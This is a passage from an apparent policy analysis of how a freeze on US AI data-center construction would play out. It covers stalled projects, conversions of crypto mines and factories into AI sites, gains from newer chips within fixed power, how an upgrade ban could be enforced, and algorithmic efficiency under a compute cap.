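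A freeze would remove only capacity that developers would otherwise have built, and many announced projects will never open. In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 GW of capacity planned for that year showed no signs of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). For the United States alone, Sightline expected about 12 GW in 2026 but found only 5 GW under construction. News outlets interpreted this to mean that half of the year's data centers faced delay or cancellation.

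Knuhtsen and colleagues reject that claim. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent for sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for leased sites. They also found from satellite images that the top two companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They think most of the missing capacity was never realistic, because its developers announced opening dates before securing financing, equipment or a grid connection. SemiAnalysis competes with the firms it criticizes, but the Abilene campus fits its account. In April, Epoch AI first expected the campus to be complete in the third quarter, and the last buildings came online early in the fourth.

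Power shortages account for much of the gap between plans and construction. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator had received requests to connect more than 410 GW of large new loads, mostly data centers, although demand in Texas has never exceeded about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of the data-center requests as phantom demand. Developers' inexperience is another reason to doubt the plans. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest US projects, totaling 87 GW, came from companies that had never built a data center. It forecasts 118 GW of running US capacity in 2030, including sites already open, which is barely a third of what developers have announced.

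Local opposition mostly stops projects early. The four Indiana counties that Knuhtsen and colleagues examined had no data centers when they adopted moratoria, and Maine had less than 5 MW planned when its legislature passed a statewide freeze. The Stargate site in New Mexico is a serious exception. Regulators there received about 7,155 public comments on its gas-fired power plants and ordered a hearing. The state also refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and the site still needed the pipeline after Oracle switched from turbines to fuel cells. Nearly a quarter of Stargate's planned capacity is therefore running late, even without a freeze.

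High failure rates weaken the case for a freeze on new projects only, because many of those projects would have failed or been delayed anyway. They are a poor argument against the effect of a stop-work freeze, which would halt sites that already have land, equipment and construction crews. Such sites usually open within months of their planned dates.

A freeze that stopped new projects but let existing ones continue might also allow some of the exempt sites to open earlier than they otherwise would. Developers now compete for scarce transformers, turbines, electricians and grid connections, and the exempt sites would face less competition for them.

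## Turning crypto mines, factories and warehouses into AI data centers

A developer can avoid the wait for a grid connection by taking over a site that already has one, such as a smelter or cryptocurrency mine that draws hundreds of megawatts. In Texas, the queue of large customers asking to connect to the main grid grew from 63 GW in 2024 to 226 GW by December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026).

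Cryptocurrency mines are the main candidates for conversion. A Bitcoin mine is a shed or a group of shipping containers full of machines that guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the first miner to guess right earns new bitcoins. The chips in these machines can do nothing else, including AI work. Converting a mine keeps the land, the substation and the right to draw power, but replaces nearly everything else.

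Miners have good reason to convert. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific, a Texas company that began as a Bitcoin miner, lost 56 cents before overheads on every dollar of bitcoin it mined for itself, but earned 59 cents on every dollar its data-center tenants paid (Core Scientific, 2026).

### From a mining shed to an AI hall

Cooling is the largest change. Many mines blow outside air past the machines, which takes little electricity. Cambridge University's estimates of Bitcoin's power use assume that cooling and other overhead add 1 to 20 percent to what the machines draw. For liquid-cooled AI racks, that overhead is typically about 40 percent. A 100 MW connection that ran 83 to 99 MW of mining machines would therefore run only about 71 MW of AI hardware.

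Actual plans come close to that ratio. Core Scientific expects 430 MW of grid power at a new site in Hunt County, Texas, to support 285 MW that it can lease, according to Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350MW, Secures 590MW CoreWeave Build for Early 2027 Completion*.

Crypto mines often have no backup power. A mine can switch off at any moment and lose only the income it would have earned while off. Some Texas miners are paid to switch off when the grid is short of power. An AI data center needs batteries and generators, because an outage cuts off customers and destroys any training progress since the last saved copy of the model. If the mine got cheap power by agreeing to switch off on demand, the new tenant also needs a firmer power contract or its own generators.

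The floor may also have to change, because a full AI rack weighs well over a ton. Mining machines are light, and operators often stack them in containers, as EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) describes.

Mining machines also exchange very little data, so a converted hall needs a new, much faster network between its racks and fiber to the outside. EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, found that miners had set up near underused power plants, hydroelectric dams and gas wells, where electricity was cheap. Such places may have poor data links, which would make them better suited to reinforcement learning than to pretraining.

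### Core Scientific and CoreWeave

The best-documented conversions are Core Scientific's for the cloud company CoreWeave. Fortune (2025) reports that CoreWeave itself started as a cryptocurrency miner in 2016 and switched to AI in 2019. In July 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion. The deal had collapsed by November, according to Structure Research's *Core Scientific reports 3Q25 results* (2025), but CoreWeave remained a tenant.

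Only a little over half of the roughly 590 MW in CoreWeave's contract is on old mining sites, with 262 MW in Denton, Texas, and 65 MW in Marble, North Carolina. Rallies, an investment-news site, lists those two as expansions of existing sites and describes the campuses in Oklahoma and Georgia as greenfield, meaning on undeveloped land.

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists the Denton project as starting on November 1, 2024 and finishing on December 29, 2025, at an estimated cost of $635 million. By the end of 2025, Core Scientific had delivered only 67 MW there, about a quarter of the total, according to Rallies. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, which started on bare land, had its first building running after 16 months. On this evidence, construction is not much faster on a converted site than on a new one. Conversion mainly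 shortens the three to six years that developers usually spend on preparation before they break ground.

Core Scientific was billing tenants for 225 MW in the first quarter of 2026, 395 MW in the second and 485 MW in the third. The third-quarter figure comes from NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Core Scientific expects to finish the 590 MW by early 2027. If the 485 MW is IT power, it could run about 600,000 H100-equivalents using the type of chip installed in Abilene, nearly as many as SpaceXAI had in total at the end of 2025.

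The cost per megawatt is harder to establish. From the start of 2024 through June 2026, Core Scientific spent about $1.8 billion on property and equipment, or roughly $4 million for each of the 437 MW it was billing for in mid-July. This figure is only a rough guide because it includes spending on unfinished halls and leaves out unpaid bills and anything CoreWeave bought directly.

By comparison, an AI data center costs $8 million to $14 million per megawatt without its computers and $21 million to $31 million with them, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, so even a free building would save less than half of the total. Tenants seem willing to pay for the speed, though: CoreWeave funded $226 million of the $279 million that Core Scientific spent on capital projects in the last quarter of 2025.

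### Other miners' AI leases

Large cloud companies have signed similar deals. Amazon's cloud business took a 15-year lease on 300 MW from the miner Cipher, and Microsoft signed a five-year contract for computing power at another miner IREN's campus in Childress, Texas, according to Blockport's *AWS, Microsoft Lease Miner Power for AI Data Centers*. Riot, a third miner, has leased out part of its campus in Rockdale, Texas, where an aluminum smelter once stood. The schedule for the larger of its two leases runs into 2028, according to its law firm, Foley.

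| Company | Tenant | Contracted power | Schedule or progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | 590 MW | Due in full by early 2027 |
| Cipher | Amazon | 300 MW | Delivery due to begin in July 2026 |
| IREN (Childress) | Microsoft | 200 MW of IT power | Chips due through 2026 |
| Riot (Rockdale) | AMD and a second tenant | 241 MW of IT power | First 96 MW of the larger lease due December 2027 |
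| Hut 8 (two campuses) | Not named | 949 MW of IT power | Greenfield sites |

Some crypto miners' AI leases are for new sites rather than converted mines. The Block reports that the miner Hut 8 has leased out 704 MW at Beacon Point in Texas and 245 MW at River Bend. Value The Markets' *Hut 8's Share Surge Following Strategic Data Center Lease Announcement* describes both as greenfield developments, so a freeze on new sites would affect them like any other developer's projects.

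Counts of AI deals by former Bitcoin miners include such sites. *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein found more than 20 of these deals as of July 2026, covering about 7.5 GW of facility power. The three companies in the title are Applied Digital, TeraWulf and Hut 8.

Most of this capacity was not yet running. In June 2026, the investment manager VanEck estimated that only about 25 percent of the AI capacity leased from listed miners had power, according to Blockport's *Wall Street Prices AI-Leased Megawatts Above Built Capacity*. VanEck also estimated that miners were about $50 billion short of the funding they would soon need. If the 25 percent figure applies to Bernstein's total, about 2 GW had power and 5.5 GW was still to come.

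### xAI's factory in Memphis

The most famous conversion is xAI's data center in a former factory in Memphis. In 2024, xAI wanted a site for 100,000 H100s, and builders quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data center, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. The company instead chose a factory where Electrolux had made household appliances until 2020. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, by infrastructureresearch, reports that the building had 785,000 square feet of space and floors strong enough for server racks, and that a holding company had bought it in December 2023 for $35 million. But it came with only 15 MW of electricity, about a tenth of what the chips needed.

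Musk said in September 2024 that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Michigan Public, 2024). xAI then doubled the site to around 200,000 GPUs in roughly 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives an estimate of around 15 months for large training sites built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. By September 2025 the factory, now called Colossus 1, was using about 300 MW, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025).

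Using an existing building saved xAI the time needed to construct a shell, but the company still had to find power. According to gentic.news' *Colossus 1 & 2*, crews built a 150 MW substation in 97 days, which normally takes two and a half years. Gas turbines with a capacity of 420 MW, at first without permits, powered the site while the grid connection was unfinished. Few developers could count on a utility to work that fast or on regulators to tolerate the turbines.

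An old building can also limit how chips are networked. Lockwood says the first 100,000 chips sit in four halls of 25,000 each, and mentions rumors that the halls cannot work as a single system. But xAI and Nvidia described the site as one coherent training cluster.

xAI has since repeated the approach at a larger scale. By early 2026 it had three converted buildings near the Tennessee–Mississippi border, with 2.6 million square feet of space and a 1.2 GW gas plant, according to measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. One of them houses Colossus 2, the current record holder. A freeze that stopped new buildings but allowed conversions could therefore still let the record for a single site rise, if developers found enough turbines and transformers.

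### How much power the mines have

EIA knew of 137 American crypto mines in early 2024 and had power figures for 101 of them. Those 101 could together draw 10,275 MW, an average of about 100 MW each. Nobody has published a newer count of the same kind, but estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use offer a check.

Bitcoin mining worldwide was using electricity at a rate of 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. That is a constant draw of about 22 GW. The American share is uncertain. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* covers a 2024 survey of 49 companies, and the United States accounted for 75 percent of the power they reported. But those companies ran only about half of the network. If none of the other miners were in the United States, the American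 share would be about 36 percent.

If mines use 80 percent of their capacity on average, as EIA assumes, those shares imply 10 to 20 GW of American mining capacity. The Energy Department's estimate is lower. It put the industry's consumption at around 50 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to EPRI, a power-industry research institute, and that would take about 7 GW of capacity. Ten gigawatts is a reasonable central figure. With liquid cooling, it would support around 7 GW of IT power, enough to run chips of the type used in Abilene with the combined computing power of about 9 million H100s.

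Miners have already promised much of this to AI tenants. Without Hut 8's greenfield sites, Bernstein's 7.5 GW falls to about 6 GW, some of which is also on new land. At least 4 GW of mining power therefore probably remains uncommitted. Some of it will never suit AI because the sites are too remote or their power is too unreliable.

Converting all the uncommitted mines and finishing all the leased ones would add about 6 GW of IT power to the roughly 26 GW of AI capacity now running in the United States. The power needed for frontier training doubles each year, so an increase of about a quarter would cover less than four months of growth. Most of the new capacity would take a year or more to arrive and would be spread across sites so small that a frontier developer would have to link many of them for one training run.

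Analysts' forecasts of growth without a freeze already include the leased sites. Allowing those conversions would preserve some of that growth, and only the uncommitted mines could add to it. A freeze would make the uncommitted mines' grid connections more valuable, so more of their owners would probably convert.

### Conversion or construction?

Little of a crypto mine may survive its conversion into a data center. In March 2026 Core Scientific restated its results for 2024 and most of 2025 because it had overstated the value of mining assets it had committed to demolish. It described the work as the "conversion of certain facilities". Texas classed the Denton project as "Renovation/Alteration", although the work also included a new office building. At Pecos, Texas, Core Scientific is constructing a 431,000-square-foot building for 185 MW on the site of a mine, according to BitcoinMiningStock's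 *Core Scientific, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

In ordinary language, demolishing a crypto mine's shed and building a data hall in its place is construction, even if the hall uses the old substation. The argument for calling it conversion is that the site need not draw more electricity from the grid than before. Lawmakers who mainly want to protect electricity bills could reasonably exempt it for that reason, though AI data-center operators are less willing than crypto miners to switch off when demand peaks. Lawmakers who want to slow AI have no reason to exempt it, because it adds AI computing power just as a new site would.

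| | AI hardware in a mine's old building | Demolition and a new hall on the same connection | AI hardware in an empty factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work freeze | Halted, with some room for dispute | Halted | Halted |
| New-start freeze | Continues if it counts as an upgrade | Probably halted | Probably halted |
| Permit freeze | Continues unless it needs a new permit | Halted if it needs a new permit | Halted if it needs a new permit |

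The stop-work freeze in the U.S. Senate bill comes closest to settling whether these conversions count as construction. Under its definition, filling an empty factory with AI hardware is construction even if the building itself is unchanged. The dispute would be over mines that already meet the bill's design test. One liquid-cooled mining machine draws 5.3 kW, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a mine of more than 20 MW that uses such machines qualifies through its cooling alone. Its owner could claim to run an existing AI data center and argue that replacing the machines is not "upgrading" in the narrow sense. That argument would fail if the owner demolished the building.

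Under a freeze on new starts, the owner of a crypto mine would try to present its conversion to an AI data center as an upgrade of a running site. That is plausible for work inside the existing building, but a new hall looks like a new start. Much would depend on whether the law counted crypto mines as data centers. The argument would not work for an empty factory, which has no running data center to upgrade.

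Under a permit freeze, whether a site could be converted would depend on which permits it needs. In New York, conversions that need only local approvals could go ahead, but a mine that never had backup power would have to apply for air permits for backup generators. Little computing power is at stake there. According to the Congressional Research Service, 11 mining operators in New York use about 7.7 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 0.9 GW.

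Lawmakers could avoid the question by limiting the power each site supplies to AI hardware. A crypto mine could then keep mining but could not switch to AI, whether or not its owner reused the building. A site that already ran AI could still install faster chips, as long as they drew no more power than the old ones.

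## Newer chips in existing buildings

An AI data center that already uses all its available power can still add computing capacity by switching to newer chips that do more computation per watt. This doesn't require a new building or a larger grid connection.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes how Meta planned a 150 MW data center by taking the power as fixed and looking for the setup that would do the most training within it. By the paper's figures, the site had enough power for 108,000 H100s or 86,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Each GB200 trains models 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so the whole site would train them 1.9 times as fast with GB200s.

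Meta raised a site's total computing power by about 11 percent by limiting each GB200 chip to 960 W, down from the 1,200 W it can draw. The limit slowed each chip by about 4 percent but freed enough power for 12,000 more chips.

### From the H100 to Vera Rubin

The table gives peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The power figures include each chip's share of the power used by the server and network, but not cooling. The figures for the older chips come from Epoch AI.

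| Hardware | Trillion FLOP per second per watt, 8-bit | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 | 690 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.4 | 1,210 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin, low estimate | 4.8–5.8 | 2,400–2,900 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin, Nvidia's own design | 7.0 | 3,500 |
| Google's chips, average since the fifth generation | 2.0 | 1,010 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.5 | 750 |

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's current generation, and its power use is still uncertain. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100 MW site, or 2,500 W each. But *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi, puts a rack of 72 at roughly 190 to 230 kW, which comes to between 3,000 and 3,600 W per GPU once other IT equipment is included. Power management probably explains most of the gap. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia expects to fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into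 a given power supply by smoothing out peaks and taking other measures. For an old building, the lower estimate of how many GPUs will fit is safer.

On these figures, the speed per watt of Nvidia's chips has risen 3.5- to 5-fold in the four years since the H100, or 37 to 50 percent a year. The gain is much smaller in 16-bit arithmetic, where the H100 delivers 0.7 trillion FLOP per second per watt, the GB200 1.2, and Vera Rubin between 1.1 and 1.6. Rubin may be no more efficient than the GB200 for a developer that trains in 16-bit. Most of Nvidia's recent improvement has been in less precise arithmetic, which helps a developer only if its models train well at that lower precision.

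Google's newest chips are well above its average in performance per watt. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that Ironwood, the seventh generation, delivers 2.8 times the H100's performance per watt. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat writes that Google promises up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt from the eighth generation. Some of that gain may come from lower precision too. Vahdat's figure of nearly three times Ironwood's computing power per group of linked chips compares the new training chip's 4-bit speed with Ironwood's 8-bit speed.

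Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) advertises four times the energy efficiency of Trainium2 servers, which is harder to reconcile with the chips' specifications. Each Trainium3 chip has only 1.9 times the 8-bit speed of a Trainium2, so it would have to draw about half as much power to be four times as efficient at peak speed. The fourfold figure more likely describes particular workloads.

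### What OpenAI's power figures imply

A developer's fleet improves more slowly than the newest chip, because most of its chips are a year or more old. The best public evidence comes from OpenAI, whose power capacity grew 9.5-fold, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold over the same period. This implies that capacity per watt grew 1.8-fold in two years, or about a third a year.

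| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 920 |

Because Epoch AI derived the capacity from the power and Nvidia's sales mix, the gain of a third a year is what OpenAI would have achieved if it had bought the same mix of chips as everyone else. The alternative estimate from cloud spending gives 506,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 1.64 million for 2025, which would mean capacity per watt barely changed in 2025. But the 2024 spending estimate has a very wide margin of error, and a flat year is hard to believe when GB200s were replacing H100s as the standard purchase.

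Other evidence supports a similar or slightly higher rate. At the largest AI data centers, computing capacity has doubled every seven months and power capacity every ten months, which implies that computing capacity per watt grew about 43 percent a year. Vahdat reports that Google's data centers deliver six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years ago, which also works out to about 43 percent a year. Over a longer period, the energy efficiency of leading chips has grown 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

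OpenAI could also gain computing power by replacing its older chips. If it had replaced every chip it was using at the end of 2025 with Vera Rubin, the same 1.9 GW would have supported at least 4.6 million H100-equivalents, 2.6 times as many as it had.

### A 100 MW site over four years

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and can never get more. At the end of each year, its operator replaces a quarter of the original hardware with the best available. The best chip at the start is Vera Rubin, at the low estimate of 2,430 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and speed per watt then improves by 40 percent a year. The table shows the site's capacity in H100-equivalents for different starting chips.

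| | Starts with H100s | Starts with GB200s | Starts with Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 69,000 | 121,000 | 243,000 |
| Year 1 | 137,000 | 176,000 | 267,000 |
| Year 2 | 239,000 | 265,000 | 326,000 |
| Year 3 | 388,000 | 401,000 | 432,000 |
| Year 4 | 604,000 | 604,000 | 604,000 |

After four years of chip replacement, the site that starts with GB200s would have five times its original capacity. Frontier training compute has been growing that much every year, so the four years of replacement would provide one year of growth at the old rate. If speed per watt improved by a third a year instead of 40 percent, the site's capacity would grow 4.3-fold.

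Sites with older chips gain the most from replacing them. The H100 site doubles its capacity in the first year, while the Vera Rubin site gains only 10 percent. If a freeze began now, many sites would still be running H100s and GB200s, so replacement would help most in the early years of the freeze.

The computing power available to the largest training run can grow faster than the site's total. Friar writes that OpenAI trains frontier models on "premium hardware" and serves high-volume workloads on cheaper equipment. After the first year, the quarter of the GB200 site with new chips would have 85,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 30,000 before the replacement. A training run that had used a quarter of the site could move to the new chips and go 2.8 times as fast, while the site's total computing power would have risen 45 percent.

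A four-year cycle is not unusually short. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), a third of operators said they typically replace servers every three years or less, although 18 percent wait six years or more. The survey covered operators of all kinds of data centers, and AI servers cost far more than ordinary ones.

### Fitting dense racks into older halls

New AI hardware needs much more power and cooling per rack than most existing data centers can provide. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common density is still 4 to 5 kW per rack, and that only 24 percent of sites have any rack of 30 kW or more. Meta budgeted 17.7 kW for a rack of H100s. A rack of 72 GB200s can draw 132 kW, and *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) projects more than 1 MW for racks of Rubin Ultra, a later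 Nvidia chip.

Air cooling stops being practical at about 35 kW per rack, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026). Above that, the operator has to bring liquid to the chips. In a hall designed for air cooling, the operator normally has to lay pipes and install new equipment outside to release the heat.

Meta installed GB200s at a 150 MW site made up of five traditional air-cooled buildings with no central liquid system. Each rack holds 36 GB200s instead of 72, draws about 50 kW, and has two cooling cabinets beside it. These pump liquid over the chips and release the heat into the room's air, where the building's existing system removes it. The cabinets use about 3 percent as much power as the servers. They also take up little extra floor space, because there are fewer racks of chips. By Meta's figures, 86,000 GB200s would need about 7,200 racks and cooling cabinets combined,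 compared with 6,750 racks for 108,000 H100s.

This arrangement may not work for much denser hardware. A site built for GB200s is easier to refit, since it already has liquid cooling and Nvidia uses the same family of racks for Vera Rubin. The new racks also accept water at 45°C, so in many climates the site can cool the water without chillers. Better cooling can free some power for computing. If an operator cut cooling and other overhead from 40 percent of IT power to 20 percent, the same grid connection could run 17 percent more hardware.

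The wiring inside the building is a separate obstacle. At Meta's site, each panel that feeds the racks supplies up to 197.5 kW, and one Vera Rubin rack could need that much or more. Each main switchboard above those panels has about 2.7 MW for computers, enough for two 1 MW racks. The remaining 0.7 MW, a quarter of the total, could not power a third, although the operator could use some of it for smaller equipment.

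Ardestani and colleagues found that 5 to 10 percent of their site's power was stranded even with 50 kW racks. Some switchboards had power to spare while others were close to their limits. In a large training run, the chips work in step, so those on the switchboard closest to its limit limit the speed of all the others. Moving racks to even out the load would have required re-laying much of the fiber. For an ordinary refit, a loss of this size would reduce the gain from new chips but not come close to canceling it.

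A refit takes a hall offline, but faster chips can make up the lost computing within months. Suppose the hall closes for six months. If the operator replaces H100s with Vera Rubin chips, which are 3.5 times as fast, the hall makes up the loss in less than three months after it reopens. With GB200s, which are only twice as fast, it takes six months. Companies that rent space to many customers have less freedom to close a hall. TeleGeography's *AI's Impact on Data Center Deployments and Operations* notes that they have to rework power and cooling while still serving existing tenants.

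The larger cost is the hardware itself. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so refitting the 100 MW site would cost about $2.6 billion, or $650 million a year over four years. The operator would also write off the remaining value of the old chips. If a developer rents its chips, as OpenAI mostly does, the cloud provider would have to agree to replace them early and would want payment for doing so.

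### New chips with no new halls to fill

Operators normally have little reason to remove a working chip, since they can put new chips in a new hall and keep earning money from the old ones. A freeze on new halls would give them more reason to replace old chips, because each one would be using power that a better chip could use.

Enough new chips would be available to replace the old ones very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so that year's new chips had twice the capacity of all earlier ones combined. If the stock tripled again in 2026, from 16 million H100-equivalents to 48 million, it grew by 32 million. The United States would likely get three-quarters of that added capacity, which would need about 20 GW as GB200s or 10 GW as Vera Rubin chips. The country has about 26 GW of AI capacity running, so another year of production at the 2026 level could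 refit roughly 40 to 75 percent of it.

If the operator of the GB200 site replaced the oldest half of its hardware each year instead of the oldest quarter, its capacity would grow 1.9-fold in one year and 3.4-fold in two, compared with 2.2-fold in two years on the slower schedule. At the fivefold trend, the two-year growth would take about nine months on the faster schedule and six on the slower one.

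A new chip adds less computing capacity in an old hall than in a new one, because the operator loses the capacity of the chip it replaces. Vera Rubin hardware that replaces H100s adds about 72 percent as much capacity as it would in a new hall. If it replaces GB200s, it adds half as much. The hardware costs the same either way, though reusing a hall saves the $12 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for a new building and its utilities. A halt would probably reduce demand for chips somewhat, which would lower their prices.

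Companies could afford a fast refit if they kept spending at close to the current rate. Replacing the hardware in 13 GW, half the country's running capacity, would cost about $340 billion a year. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. A halt to construction would also free electricians and cooling equipment for refits.

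How many new chips go into existing buildings depends on the type of freeze. A freeze on permits or new starts would leave years of unfinished projects to house new chips, so operators would be slow to remove old ones. The shift to existing buildings would be strongest under a law that stopped all construction but still allowed chip replacement, as the federal bill would if "upgrading" is read narrowly. The bill's export ban would add to the shift by keeping chips in the country.

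### If the law bans upgrades

On the broad reading of that word, the 100 MW site would stay at its starting capacity. With GB200s, it would have 121,000 H100-equivalents after two years, instead of 265,000 on the four-year cycle or about 410,000 on the faster one. A ban on upgrades would remove more than half of the capacity the site could otherwise reach. The site's capacity might even shrink over time, since manufacturers eventually stop making old chips and the operator would run out of identical replacements.

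Operators could still make small gains by tuning their existing hardware. Ardestani and colleagues increased training speed by 2 to 3 percent by measuring actual power use and raising each chip's power limit from 960 to 1,020 W. Software that continually adjusts those limits gained about 2 percent more. Using less precise arithmetic could bring a much larger gain, because GB200s run 4-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 8-bit. If developers could train frontier models in 4-bit arithmetic without losing quality, they could nearly double their effective speed with no new hardware, and a ban on upgrades would not cover this change.

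The ban would be difficult to enforce from outside the buildings. Satellite images show equipment that indicates a site's power, but replacing chips without changing the power need not change that equipment. Converting from air to liquid cooling might add visible equipment, but cabinets like Meta's would add nothing outdoors. Epoch AI usually infers a site's chips from its opening date and what its owner was buying at the time. That method assumes the chips date from around when the building opened, which is what an inspector would need to check.

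Inspections and sales records would work better. Refilling a 100 MW site takes roughly 400 Vera Rubin racks, so many workers and suppliers would know about it. Inspectors could record the serial numbers of installed chips and check them again on unannounced visits. Regulators could also require Nvidia and AMD to report where each shipment goes. Google and Amazon would need separate rules because they design their own chips and can install them in their own buildings without a sale. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Google's chips, so import records could provide a count that doesn't depend on Google.

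## Getting more from the same compute through better algorithms

Better algorithms make a cap on training compute less effective, because developers can train a more capable model with the same number of FLOPs. They don't raise the cap itself, since a developer that learns to train the same model with half the operations still has the same chips running at the same speed. Reassigned chips, half-finished campuses, converted mines and newer hardware, by contrast, can all add physical compute during a freeze. None of the proposed freezes restricts research on algorithms.

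### Effective compute on a fixed budget

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. To measure a gain, a developer compares the compute its new model used with the compute its old methods would have needed to do as well. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* If a developer's 2026 model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. Davidson guesses that AI companies calculate their gains this way. The developer estimates the figure for the old methods from a scaling curve, which shows how performance rose as it trained larger models with those methods.

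Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. The table starts from a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, near the top of outside estimates for early 2026, and holds physical compute there for three years. The last column shows the case without a freeze, in which physical compute grows fivefold and efficiency triples each year.

| | Fixed budget, efficiency doubles yearly | Fixed budget, efficiency triples | Fixed budget, efficiency grows tenfold | No freeze, efficiency triples |
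|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Year 1 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Year 2 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ | 2.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Year 3 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ | 3.4 × 10³⁰ |

If efficiency triples each year, the developer's third-year model would be as good as one trained with 27 times the compute using the original methods. On a logarithmic scale, a developer with a fixed compute budget would keep 41 percent of the growth in effective compute it would have had without a freeze. That share would be 30 percent if efficiency doubled each year and 59 percent if it grew tenfold. The effect of a cap on capability therefore depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure.

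### How fast efficiency has grown

The best-known older estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. They considered only pretraining, and fitted a statistical model to data on the size of language models and the amount of text used to train them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, and a paper by Gundlach and colleagues put it at around threefold for open models.

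Later estimates are higher and less consistent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several, with central values from 3- to 20-fold a year and margins of error that run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The post's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. That estimate includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

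One common method tracks how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Few models have public compute estimates, so a single pair of models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would grow more than 200-million-fold in a year. Statistical models avoid such extremes but need stronger assumptions. According to the Epoch AI post, an earlier paper by the same author assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

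The highest estimates also measure progress in reproducing existing capabilities with less compute, which matters less under a cap. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the gain at 16- to 60-fold a year by tracking the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute. Such a model often comes from a developer that is catching up, and it may have been trained on the output of a larger model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but by itself it does not let the leading developer build a better model within a fixed compute budget.

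Comparing two models with the same training compute is more relevant. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much as GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's models on that test and estimated a gain of two- to fivefold a year. This is one benchmark, and developers can tune models to benchmarks, but it at least shows that large gains are possible with no extra compute in the training run.

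### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even a correct estimate of past gains could overstate what developers would achieve under a freeze, because some gains grow with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods at different amounts of compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient.

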